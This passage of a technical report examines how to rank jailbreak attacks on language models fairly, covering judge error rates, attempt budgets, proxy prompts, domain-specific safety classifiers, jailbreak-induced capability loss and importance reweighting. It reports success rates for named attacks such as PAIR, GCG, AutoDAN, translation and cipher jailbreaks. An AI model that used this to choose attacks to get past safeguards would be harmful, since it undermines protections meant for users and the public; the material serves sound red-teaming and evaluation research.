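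With 50 requests per attack, the standard error of each of those gaps is about 9 points, so the choice of requests does not explain the reversal. But Nguyen and colleagues ran each setup only once, on one model. They also changed both the number of responses and the number of starting points for rewriting, and a search from one starting point may get stuck where a search from five would not. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol can change the order of the attacks, but not how much of the swing came from the response count.

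### How a judge's mistakes reach the ranking

A judge reports a success either because it recognises a real one or because it wrongly credits a failure. Call the chance that it recognises a real success its true positive rate (TPR), and the chance that it credits a failure its false positive rate (FPR). If an attack truly succeeds on a share v of requests, with one response per request, then

expected ASR = TPR · v + FPR · (1 − v)

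Chouldechova and colleagues show that two models with the same true jailbreak success rate of 50 percent can score 46 and 60 percent under a judge that is 80 percent accurate on both. The judge's errors lower the measured rate for one model and raise it for the other.

The same thing can happen with two attacks on one model. Suppose attack A truly succeeds on 30 percent of requests and attack B on 20 percent, and the judge recognises 90 percent of real successes by either. If it credits 5 percent of A's failures and 30 percent of B's, the expected scores are

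A: 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 30.5%
B: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 42%

The weaker attack wins by more than 11 points. It would take the lead once the judge counted about 16 percent of its failures as successes.

If a judge is better than chance and equally inaccurate for every attack, its errors shrink the expected gaps between attacks but don't change their order. The formula becomes FPR + (TPR − FPR) · v, which rises with v. The order can change if the error rates differ between attacks, and they often will, because attacks affect the response in different ways. For instance, attacks that append meaningless strings can confuse a model into rambling, and Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judges mistake some of this rambling for compliance.

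Larger attempt budgets make false positives worse. If a judge wrongly marks 5 percent of failed responses as successful, and its errors are independent, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 64 percent of requests (1 − 0.95²⁰) when it has 20 tries at each. For attacks with several tries, the error rates in the formula must therefore describe the whole procedure rather than single responses.

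This effect probably occurred in an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, who sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted all of the requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80 percent, and a language model with a scoring rubric counted 50 percent. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42 percent, though informally and without written criteria. Some responses without refusal phrases were incoherent text containing a few words from the request.

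### The same attacks under different judges

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models to 17 jailbreaks. They then compared the jailbreak ranking based on these ratings with the rankings from nine automated judges. The ranking from a search for refusal phrases had a Spearman correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.16 for a GPT-4 judge that rated harmfulness, 0.82 for a classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark, and 0.85 and 0.90 for the two versions of the team's own judge. That judge gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is.

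A negative correlation means that the phrase search tended to give higher scores to jailbreaks that people rated lower. Souly and colleagues explain this with two further experiments, which showed that jailbreaks often make a model less capable as well as less likely to refuse, so a strong disguise may prevent a refusal but spoil the answer. One example they give is translating requests into Scots Gaelic, a jailbreak whose inventors reported a 43 percent success rate against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a bomb-making answer that the inventors had shown in part, the full responses contained nothing usable about explosives.

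Nguyen and colleagues found much the same on three small open-weight models. They ran the eight attacks and 50 requests described earlier on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B as well as Qwen3-8B, and judged the results in three ways. The rubric judge was Qwen3-30B, a language model, following the scoring instructions of Souly and colleagues. Averaged over the three models, the success rates were:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
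|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation into languages with little training data ranked first under the phrase search and last under the rubric. This may be because in 31 of the attack's 50 final responses on Vicuna, the model translated the request back into English instead of answering it. Across all eight attacks, the rank correlation between the phrase search and the rubric is about −0.46, close to what Souly and colleagues found against human ratings. The classifier scored DeepInception at zero while the rubric judge ranked it second, so the judges differ in more than strictness.

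Part of this gap comes from the unequal number of attempts. The phrase search counted a request as a success if any of an attack's responses contained no refusal, and translation had four responses while DeepInception had one. Nguyen and colleagues also did not check the rubric judge against independent human labels. Qwen3-30B wrote the persuasion prompts and guided PAIR's search by judging each attempt, so it was not an independent judge of those two attacks. The collapse of translation is convincing because the failure is visible in the responses, but the rubric's order among the middle attacks is much less convincing.

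*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to leave less to the judge's discretion by giving it a checklist, for each harmful question, of the facts and steps that a useful answer must contain. The judge only marks which ones appear. Huang, Wang and colleagues scored ten attacks with this checklist and with three other sets of judging instructions. Their published success rates give rank correlations with the checklist of 0.82 for the rubric of Souly and colleagues, 0.73 for PAIR's own judge and 0.72 for HarmBench's instructions. AutoDAN came first under the checklist, at 30.1 percent, while SCAV came first under the other three. SCAV's checklist score was 27.6 percent, only 2.5 points below AutoDAN's, so the choice of judge here affects the order of the attacks much more than it affects which ones are worth running.

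The attack FSJ moved furthest in the ranking, from last under the checklist, with 0.8 percent, to fifth under HarmBench's instructions, with 36.3 percent. Huang and colleagues had a language model pick out responses likely to mislead judges. Under HarmBench's instructions, garbled responses scored 36 percent on average and responses that merely reworded the request scored 64 percent, compared with 4 and 5 percent under the checklist. Against the same two models, FSJ produced 69 garbled responses and 251 that misunderstood the question, while SCAV produced none and 71. The false positive rate in the formula above therefore differs between attacks because they tend to fail in different ways.

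Scores also depend on which language model acts as the judge. When Huang and colleagues gave the same instructions to three different models, the variance in a response's scores was about four times as high under Souly and colleagues' rubric as under the checklist. But they did not show that the checklist is closer to human opinion, and two judges may correlate highly only because they make the same mistake.

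Judges can disagree more about attacks that run over several turns, since a model may refuse the final request after supplying useful pieces of the answer earlier. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, compares each attack's success rate under its own judge with its rate when three judges had to agree. The rates fell most for FITD and CoA, whose own judges were permissive, and changed less for Crescendo and X-Teaming. Part of the gap between published scores therefore came from the inventors' choice of judge.

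Recent judges match human labels more closely. Mu tested six judges on 400 labelled responses from one dataset and 330 from another, using the same language model for the five that need one. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions, was the most accurate on both, at 92.3 and 95.2 percent, with false positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 percent. Souly and colleagues' rubric came second, and HarmBench's classifier was close behind. The team that built JADES also built the first dataset, which could favour JADES, but JADES also ranked first on the second.

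The second dataset contains no outright refusals, so it tests the harder cases. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, was 85.5 percent accurate on it, but more than a third of the responses it labeled as successes were failures. It also missed some real successes, which partly offset the false ones in the total. Mu's figures imply that the judge's labels gave a success rate of about 26 percent, compared with 22 percent from the human labels. Even when the overall rate is nearly right, the ranking of attacks can be wrong if the false successes come mostly from one attack and the missed ones from another.

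### What must match before a reversal counts as failed transfer

An evaluator can attribute a change in the ranking to the new prompts or the new model only if each attack gets the same number of target calls in both tests, with the same stopping rule, helper model and search settings. Both tests should also use the same judge model, judge instructions and success threshold, and the same randomness settings on the target where the evaluator can control them. Filters and other defences on the target need not match, because they are part of the system being tested. If they change the order of the attacks, the ranking from the first test has failed to transfer.

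The shared budget should match the number of attempts the target allows. If a provider suspends accounts after a handful of suspicious requests, attacks should be ranked by their results on the surrogate after a handful of calls. A large budget on a weak surrogate may also fail to separate the best attacks. At the end of the tests by He and colleagues, four of the 11 attacks had success rates between 95 and 99 percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

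Even when the same judge scores both models, the ranking can falsely appear to reverse if the target is much harder to break than the surrogate. In this invented example, the judge recognises 90 percent of real successes for both attacks on both models, but it also counts 2 percent of attack A's failures and 10 percent of attack B's failures as successes on each model.

| Attack | True rate, surrogate | Judged rate, surrogate | True rate, target | Judged rate, target |
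|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 55% | 6% | 7% |
| B | 40% | 42% | 4% | 13% |

Attack A is truly better on both models, and the judge behaves the same way on both, but the judged order reverses. Almost every response from the target is a failure, so false positives affect the scores much more than on the surrogate, and they make up most of attack B's score. This reversal is most likely on well-defended systems, which are also the ones for which evaluators most often use a ranking from another model.

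The remedy is to label some responses by hand for each attack on each model, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, and estimate the judge's error rates separately. Solving the judge formula for the true rate gives

v = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For attack B on the target, the corrected success rate is (0.132 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.04, which matches the true rate of 4 percent. The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. A false positive rate of 10 percent estimated from 100 hand-labelled failures has a standard error of 3 percentage points, nearly as large as the 4 percent success rate being measured. A hardened target may therefore need several hundred labels per attack.

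Saving every response makes much of this possible afterwards. An evaluator can rescore old responses with a new judge, or work out the success rate at a smaller budget. If an attack's tries are independent and c of n saved responses to a request succeeded, the chance that k of them, drawn at random, include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two successes in ten responses give 20 percent for one try and 78 percent for five. For an attack that adapts as it goes, the evaluator can instead cut the record off after the first k responses, provided the attack would have searched in the same way with the smaller budget. Neither method can recover responses that an attack never collected. If a lenient judge ended a search with a false success on the third try, nobody can tell from the record whether the fourth would have worked.

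## Whether proxy prompts give the same order as the target requests

Even with the same budget, judge and model, attacks may rank differently on proxy prompts than on the target requests. The two sets can differ in topic, technical detail, how clearly the requests break the developer's policy, and how much skill a useful answer requires. The target model may also have filters that cover only some domains. These differences can change the order only if they hurt some attacks more than others. On current evidence, a new topic has little effect on the choice of the best attack, but a filter that the proxies never trigger could have a large effect.

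### Changes of topic

In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested how well someone could choose attacks from earlier results. They used 70 attacks, 15 open-weight models and 11,279 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education, cybersecurity, law and public harm. Six selection algorithms learned from 9,036 of the requests which attacks to use on each model. The researchers then measured how often the chosen attacks succeeded on 1,239 new requests.

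To test transfer across topics, they let the algorithms learn from five domains and tested them on the sixth, holding out each domain in turn. Averaged over domains and models, each algorithm's success rate was within about 6 percentage points of its rate after learning from all six domains. The two best algorithms still succeeded on 86 and 85 percent of requests. One of them had learned from the results of all 70 attacks on every training request, while the other had learned only from the attacks it tried.

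This is good evidence that an evaluator can choose attacks on some topics and use them on another with little loss of success. It doesn't directly measure selection regret, which would compare each choice with the best attack in the hidden domain. An algorithm that chose badly in both conditions would also show little change, and the weakest of the six succeeded on only 47 percent of requests. The best algorithms had little room for regret, because if the chosen attacks succeed 85 percent of the time, no other attack can do better by more than 15 points. These averages could still hide a larger loss for one model in one domain.

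The experiment provides very little evidence about the full order of the 70 attacks, because only the attacks that the algorithms chose could affect the result. Sixteen attacks had an average success rate of at least 60 percent across the models, so the algorithms had many good options. Suppose those 16 kept their places in a new domain while the order of the other 54 was completely reversed. That would reverse 1,431 of the 2,415 pairs of attacks and lower Kendall's tau to −0.19, but an evaluator who picked the top attack would still have zero regret.

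Huang and colleagues' results for 15 harmful topics show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Six of their ten attacks ran on all five models. Of those six, GPTFuzzer came first on 13 topics, PAIR on disinformation and DeepInception on unfair competition. The lower ranks were less stable. MultiJail, a translation attack, was last of the six on financial crime but third on discrimination, and tau between the rankings for those two topics was only 0.47. Some of this difference is probably noise, since the discrimination set has just ten questions.

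AutoDAN and SCAV had nearly equal scores, and which of them did better changed more often with the topic. AutoDAN beat SCAV on ten topics and lost on five. Both methods need access to a model's internals, so they were run on only two models.

Switching between public benchmarks also seems to change the ranking less than changing the attempt budget does. Among the eight attacks that He and colleagues compared at different budgets, only two of the 28 pairs changed order between HarmBench and JailbreakBench at 100 calls per request, and the same attack ranked first on both. The tau between the two benchmarks is 0.86, compared with 0.5 between one call and 100 calls on JailbreakBench alone. However, both benchmarks consist of plainly harmful requests, so this comparison doesn't test proxies that are much milder than the target requests.

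A small and unrepresentative set of proxies can still mislead an evaluator badly. Shukla and colleagues easily found a subset of 129 training requests that favoured a poor attack on Llama 3.1 70B. An evaluator who tried all 70 attacks on those requests would have chosen an encoding attack that succeeded on only 5 percent of the test requests. One of the selection algorithms started with the same requests in the same order, continued through the rest of the training set, and reached 67 percent. Shukla and colleagues chose the subset deliberately, so the example shows how large the regret can be, but not how often an ordinary sample would produce it.

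### Technical detail

Proxy prompts are often simpler than the requests an evaluator cares about. Shukla and colleagues labelled each request as simple or complex. A simple request states its harmful aim directly, while a complex one uses technical language that takes expertise to write and may hide the aim from a non-expert. They labelled most requests automatically with a language model and a readability formula, a method that agreed with human annotators on 89 percent of a small check set.

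Without a jailbreak, 50 percent of complex requests succeeded, compared with 39 percent of simple ones. With jailbreaks, the success rate for complex requests was about 9 points higher on average, and as much as 26 points higher for some attacks. This variation is evidence that the effect of technical wording depends on the attack.

Differences of that size can reverse an order. If one attack gains 26 points from simple to complex requests and another gains 9, the first will overtake the second unless it trailed by at least 17 points on simple requests. An evaluator who ranked the two on simple proxies could therefore pick the worse one for a technical target. The average and maximum gains are not enough to determine how many attacks changed places.

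Percentage-point gains can also differ when every attack's log-odds shift by the same amount, because the same shift changes a success rate most when the rate is near 50 percent. This probably does not explain the whole spread. The rise from 39 to 50 percent without a jailbreak is a shift in log-odds of about 0.45, which could add at most 11 points to any attack's success rate. A gain of 26 points requires a shift more than twice as large. This calculation is rough because it treats an average over many requests and models as a single probability.

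The cause of the gain is less clear. The two groups of requests may also differ in subject, because the complex ones were not simply technical versions of the simple ones. Technical language also makes a request look less like a violation, and Shukla and colleagues suggest this is why it works. So an evaluator who finds that an attack does better on technical requests can't tell whether the cause is the detail itself or that the violation is less obvious.

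### How clearly the request breaks policy

Some proxy prompts are so mild that the model answers them without a jailbreak. An attack has no refusal to overcome on these prompts, so it can only make the response worse, for instance by garbling the question or making the model more likely to refuse. A ranking on these prompts therefore measures which attacks degrade the response least.

This affects real benchmarks. In the tests by Shukla and colleagues, the average model gave a harmful answer to 44 percent of the test requests with no attack. When they kept only the ten weakest attacks and chose among them at random, the success rate was about 20 percent, less than half the rate without an attack. If a model firmly refused the plain requests, these ten attacks could not have done worse than no attack, and the gap between them and the better attacks would be different.

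Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing each topic only on models that normally refuse it. Besides their 15 core topics, they included five on which the policies of AI companies vary, such as legal and financial advice. The six attacks that ran on every model scored as follows under the checklist:

| Attack | Core topics | Topics where policies vary |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 19.7% | 17.6% |
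| PAIR | 13.8% | 16.4% |
| DRA | 12.4% | 17.0% |
| DeepInception | 8.7% | 26.0% |
| TAP | 6.2% | 21.4% |
| MultiJail | 2.6% | 18.8% |

The three weakest attacks on the core topics were the three strongest on the extra topics, and tau between the columns is −0.33. Each model was tested on a different selection of the extra topics, but the order in the first column doesn't change when the models are given the same weights there.

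The order in the second column is not reliable, because the extra topics have only 20 questions in total and the scores are close together. The disappearance of GPTFuzzer's lead is more convincing, since it beat MultiJail by 17 points on the core topics and trailed it by a point on the extra topics. A model may refuse borderline requests so weakly that almost any attack works. If so, a ranking based on those requests would be little help in judging which attack can get past a firm refusal.

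### Safeguards that cover only some domains

A commercial system may have filters for particular domains in addition to the model's own safeguards, so the safeguard an attack has to defeat can depend on the domain of the request.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model, released in November 2026. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two domains, as the only difference. If attacks ranked differently on the two versions, the cause would have to be the safeguards or noise.

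In earlier versions such as Fable 5, Anthropic says, separate classifiers checked for requests and outputs in restricted areas of biology. When a classifier flagged either, Anthropic sent the request to Opus 5, a capable model with less knowledge of biology. A jailbreak for a restricted request therefore had to evade the classifiers and persuade Fable 5 to answer. For a request about tax fraud, the biology classifiers should not fire, so the jailbreak would only have to overcome the model's own refusal.

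To see how this can reverse a ranking, let r be the chance that the model answers an attack prompt that reaches it, and f the chance that the prompt and the answer get past the classifier. If a blocked request counts as a failure, the success rate is

p = f · r

On proxies from an unguarded domain, f is 1 for every attack, so the ranking depends only on r. In an invented example, attack A has an r of 80 percent and attack B an r of 50 percent, so A leads by 30 points on the proxies. If A gets past the biology classifier 10 percent of the time and B 60 percent, then A succeeds on 8 percent of the target requests and B on 30 percent. Adding more proxies or reweighting the results would not help, because the proxies contain no information about f.

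The domain-hiding experiment by Shukla and colleagues offers little reassurance here because they ran it on open-weight models without such filters. It shows that refusals learned in training affect the choice of attack in much the same way across six domains, but it didn't test a domain with its own classifier.

Using proxies from the same broad domain may not solve the problem, because a filter's coverage can vary within that domain. Anthropic published a list of the cybersecurity harms that Fable 5's classifiers were and were not designed to prevent. In the next version, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users could search for software vulnerabilities, but the safeguards still redirected requests to develop exploits. An evaluator who used vulnerability searches as a proxy for exploit development would have tested attacks on requests that the safeguards already allowed.

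Better filters can make mild proxies less informative. Anthropic reports that its newer biology safeguards fire 85 percent less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so an evaluator who uses such questions as proxies will trigger the classifier even less often. Harmless questions about research and development in the life sciences still trigger a redirect in Fable 5.1. They are therefore better proxies for a restricted biology request, though a classifier may score them differently from a request for a weapon.

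Redirects also make it harder to judge whether an attack worked. When Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on benchmarks with its safeguards on, Opus models completed most of the tasks where a safeguard intervened. An evaluator who looks only at the final answer could credit an attack with defeating Fable when a less capable model wrote the response, so the test should record which model answered.

### The skill a useful answer needs

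A jailbreak can get past every safeguard and still produce a poor answer. This matters little if the target request is for an insulting message, which almost any model can write, but it matters a great deal if the request requires several steps of correct technical reasoning. Souly and colleagues found in two experiments that jailbreaks can make models less capable. One used models deliberately left without safety training, so that refusals could not explain a bad answer, and the other used ordinary exam questions.

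For the models without safety training, a language model had graded the answers, and it might have been unable to assess whether dangerous instructions would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, instead used harmless tasks with known answers: 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and several sets of mathematics problems. Models normally answer these, so the researchers first made them refuse by adding an instruction to the system prompt, training them further, or rewording school mathematics problems to involve bombs or drugs. To check the rewording, they also made versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if the model could solve the unicorn version.

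They then applied eight attacks and measured two things separately. One was the share of questions on which the model gave an answer instead of refusing. The other was the jailbreak tax, the proportion of the model's normal accuracy that the attack destroyed:

tax = (B − J) / B

Here B is the original model's accuracy, and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answered. If an attack gets answers to a share s of the questions, it gets correct answers to a share s · B · (1 − tax) of them.

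On Llama 3.1 70B, the PAIR attack reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 91 percent, while fine-tuning away the refusals or filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced it only a little. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack got an answer and how good the answers were. For instance, filling the prompt with examples preserved accuracy but worked on fewer than 20 percent of the biosecurity questions when the model had a system prompt with instructions to refuse.

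A ranking by refusals can therefore be wrong for a target that requires skill. Suppose attack A gets an answer on 90 percent of questions with a tax of 80 percent, and attack B gets an answer on 50 percent with a tax of 5 percent. If the model answers 94 percent of the questions correctly without an attack, A produces correct answers to 17 percent of questions and B to 45 percent. An evaluator who used requests that any willing model can fulfil would rank A ahead by 40 points.

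More recent models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of harmless biology questions. To compare the jailbreaks fairly, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer with each one and kept the best score. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7 percent.

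Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Most of the jailbreaks in the later study encode the question in a cipher, which a stronger model can decode more reliably. PAIR and TAP rewrite the prompt, and a stronger target cannot recover information that the rewriting has removed. Nikolić and colleagues did instruct TAP's helper not to change the core of the question, so this may be only part of the reason.

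### Whether lost quality carries over to harmful tasks

These studies help an evaluator only if attacks that degrade answers to mathematics or biology questions also degrade answers to harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume this. The assumption is more plausible for some causes of degradation than for others.

An attack may disguise the question so heavily that the model misreads it. In transcripts from three of the Claude models, the rate of correct decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with accuracy. A cipher is about as hard to decode whatever the message is about, so the accuracy lost to misreading should carry over well from proxy prompts to target requests.

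Another part of the loss comes from having to reason while also dealing with the jailbreak, and its size depends on the task. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0 percent on biology questions, the set that needed the least reasoning, and by 21.8 percent on graduate-level science questions, the set that needed the most. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks caused a 40 percent loss, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Recall questions would therefore be a poor proxy for a harmful project with many steps.

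However, reasoning demand may not be the same as difficulty. PAIR and TAP reduced accuracy more on school mathematics than on competition problems, and Nikolić and colleagues found no general rise in the jailbreak tax as problems got harder. Zhu and colleagues had only five sets of questions, which also differed in subject and length, and they call their pattern suggestive. An evaluator can't estimate the tax on hard problems by measuring it on easy ones and scaling it up.

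Harmless tasks also don't measure any reluctance that remains after the model starts to answer. A model might agree to discuss a weapon but stay vague about the dangerous steps, and some attacks might overcome this better than others. The reworded mathematics problems come closest to testing this, because they rely on the refusals that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned in its ordinary safety training. PAIR and TAP got answers to more than 99 percent of the problems, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26 percent. However, a mathematics problem about bombs contains no dangerous information for the model to withhold.

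Evidence from harmful tasks is mixed. Nikolić and colleagues contrast the losses that Souly and colleagues found with AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, which showed little loss of ability after a jailbreak. AgentHarm used only one jailbreak, so it could not test whether attacks rank the same by lost quality on harmless and harmful tasks.

A direct test would need several attacks, harmful tasks with checkable answers, and a version of the same model without refusals as the baseline. Nikolić and colleagues suggest cybersecurity as a source of such tasks and ask developers to give researchers access to unrestricted models. Until someone runs that test, an evaluator has better grounds for using these proxies to spot attacks that ruin most answers than for ranking attacks that degrade answers by similar amounts.

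## Reweighting proxy results to match the target requests

Some proxy sets differ from the target requests only in their mix, with too many requests of one kind and too few of another. An evaluator can correct for this by giving more weight to results on the kinds of request that are more common in the target set than in the proxy set. This requires no new tests, so the evaluator never has to send a target request to a model. But if an attack does worse on the target requests for some reason other than the mix, the weighted success rate will be wrong, and the calculation won't show the error.

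### Covariate shift and importance weights

Statisticians call a change in the mix alone "covariate shift". *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the definition that Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced in 2000. Under this definition, the inputs x have different distributions in two datasets, but the probability of each outcome y given x is the same in both.

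For a jailbreak ranking, x is a request, and y is 1 if the attack succeeds on it and 0 if it fails. Let Q(x) be the share of request x among the proxy requests and D(x) its share among the target requests. Let p(a, x) be the probability that attack a succeeds on request x, with the model, budget and judge fixed. Under covariate shift, Q and D differ, but p(a, x) is the same in both sets.

The evaluator wants V(a; D), the attack's average success rate over the target requests. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) turns it into an average over the proxies:

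V(a; D) = Σₓ D(x) · p(a, x) = Σₓ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · p(a, x)

The ratio D(x)/Q(x) is the importance weight, w(x). With n proxies drawn from Q, the evaluator can therefore estimate V by weighting each result:

estimated V(a; D) = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · yᵢ(a)

Almost every request is unique, so the evaluator can't compute weights by counting how often each one occurs in the two sets. Instead, the evaluator has to describe requests by features, such as topic or technical level, and compute the weights from those. The estimate is then correct if two conditions hold. First, among requests with the same features, an attack must have the same average chance of success in both sets. Second, any prompt that can occur in the target must also be able to occur in the source data. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) state this second condition, called overlap, as a formal assumption in *Importance Sampling is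 All You Need*. Without overlap, Q(x) is zero for some target requests, so their weights are undefined.

### An example with plain and technical requests

Suppose that 80 percent of the proxies are plain requests and 20 percent are technical, while the target has the opposite mix. Two attacks have these invented success rates:

| | Plain | Technical | Average over proxies | Average over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
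| Attack A | 60% | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| Attack B | 40% | 50% | 42% | 48% |

A ranks first on the proxies, but B ranks first on the target. The weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a plain proxy and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a technical one. With 100 proxies, A succeeds on 48 plain and 4 technical requests, and B on 32 and 10, if the results match the true rates exactly. The weighted estimates are

A: (0.25 × 48 + 4 × 4)/100 = 28%
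B: (0.25 × 32 + 4 × 10)/100 = 48%

The weights recover the target order, but at a cost in precision. The 20 technical proxies now carry 80 percent of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on them. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size here is 100²/(80 × 0.25² + 20 × 4²) = 10,000/325, or about 31, so the 100 proxies carry about as much information as 31 requests drawn from the target. B's weighted rate has a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 5 points for 100 target requests.

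*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on simulated consumer panels, calls overlap adequate if the effective sample size is more than 10 percent of the actual one, and poor if it is less than 1 percent. A jailbreak evaluator should use a stricter standard, because 10 percent of 100 proxies is only ten observations, compared with 1,000 for a panel of 10,000. The example has an effective sample size of 31 out of 100 requests, which easily passes the 10 percent test but is still too small to distinguish most pairs of attacks.

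The effective sample size can also be misleadingly high when overlap is very poor, as the paper warns. Suppose only 1 percent of proxies are technical. Each technical proxy then has a weight of 80, and a sample of 100 with one technical request has an effective size of about 1.6, because that request almost entirely determines the ranking. But about 37 percent of samples of 100 would contain no technical requests. Every proxy in them would have the same weight, so the effective sample size would be 100 despite there being no evidence on four fifths of the target. Averaging the weights before any rescaling would expose the problem, because the average should be close to 1 and here it would be about 0.2.

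### A safeguard that the proxies never trigger

Now suppose the developer has a filter that covers the target's technical requests but not the technical proxies, perhaps because the target requests are about biology and the proxies are about tax law. The filter cuts B's success rate on technical target requests from 50 to 10 percent and leaves A's unchanged. B's true rate on the target is then 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 percent, which is below A's 28 percent, so A ranks first again.

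B's weighted estimate is still 48 percent, because it comes entirely from proxies that never triggered the filter. An evaluator who relied on it would choose B and have a selection regret of 12 points, whereas using the raw proxy ranking would have led them to choose A and have no regret, though only by luck. Correcting for the mix can therefore make the choice worse when something else has changed.

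Adding the request's domain to the features would not fix the estimate. It would restore the first condition, because technical biology and technical tax requests would count as different kinds. But the proxies contain no technical biology requests, so there would be no overlap.

If the evaluator tests the right requests on a copy of the system that lacks the filter, the weights have no effect. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the same problem in another setting, where peer pressure changed a language model's answers to a fixed set of questions. Because the questions were identical with and without the pressure, every importance weight was 1 and the weighted results were the same as the unweighted ones.

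An evaluator can't detect either failure by comparing the texts of proxies and target requests, since the texts contain no information about how the target system responds. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes more generally that, for statistical guarantees under distribution shift, only labelled data can reveal what checks on unlabelled data miss. For jailbreaks, the labelled data are judged responses from the target system.

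### Estimating the weights when requests are text

The simplest way to estimate weights is to sort the requests into categories (strata) and divide each category's share of the target requests by its share of the proxy requests. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to sort safety-training prompts and evaluation prompts into harm categories. Prompts that were not clearly harmful made up 10.6 percent of the training set and 4.4 percent of the evaluation set, so matching the evaluation set would give them a weight of about 0.42. The mix affects the overall rate of harmful responses because models trained with a standard method responded harmfully to 51.8 percent of these prompts and 21.6 percent of those about illegal activity.

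With strata, the evaluator needs only each stratum's share of the target requests, not their texts. A rough estimate of the shares may be enough. In the plain-and-technical example, A leads by 20 points on plain requests and B leads by 30 on technical ones, so B ranks higher overall whenever technical requests make up more than 40 percent of the target. An evaluator who knows only that most target requests are technical can choose B, provided the two conditions hold.

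Evaluators can also define strata by difficulty. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) grouped benchmark questions into ten clusters by how well a set of models had answered them, then reweighted the results to restore the original balance of difficulty. This is attractive for jailbreak evaluation because mild proxies are often easier than the target requests. But an evaluator who has not tested the target requests does not know how difficult they are, and their difficulty on a surrogate model may predict it poorly.

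If the evaluator has the texts of some target requests, a classifier can estimate the weights without fixed categories. The evaluator pools the proxies with the target requests and trains the classifier to predict which set each request came from. If e(x) is the predicted probability that request x came from the target, then

w(x) = e(x)/(1 − e(x)) · (number of proxies / number of target requests)

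In the example, a pool of 100 proxies and 100 target requests contains 100 technical requests, 80 of them from the target. The classifier should therefore give a technical request an e of 0.8, which makes its weight 0.8/0.2 = 4, the same as before. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) notes that any classifier that outputs probabilities can estimate the weights up to a constant factor. That is enough for a ranking, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the order of the attacks.

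The probabilities need to be accurate, though, especially near 1. Raising the estimated probability that a proxy looks like a target request from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the odds from 99 to 999. A classifier can also be overconfident about texts it was trained on. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) avoids this with cross-fitting, in which the weight for each observation comes from a classifier trained without that observation.

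Text classifiers usually work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar lists. Kernel mean matching can also use embeddings, but it doesn't need a classifier. It looks for weights that bring the weighted average of the proxies' features as close as possible to the target's average. Lam, Li and Prusty (2020) try to improve this method in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*.

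Shi, Jiang and colleagues estimated the two distributions separately, fitting one neural network to embeddings of the prompts in an existing programming benchmark and another to those in a new one. They used the ratio of the two distributions to reweight four CodeLlama models' results on the old benchmark and predict their scores on the new one. The average error was about 1.1 points out of 100 on a measure of how closely the generated code resembled a reference solution.

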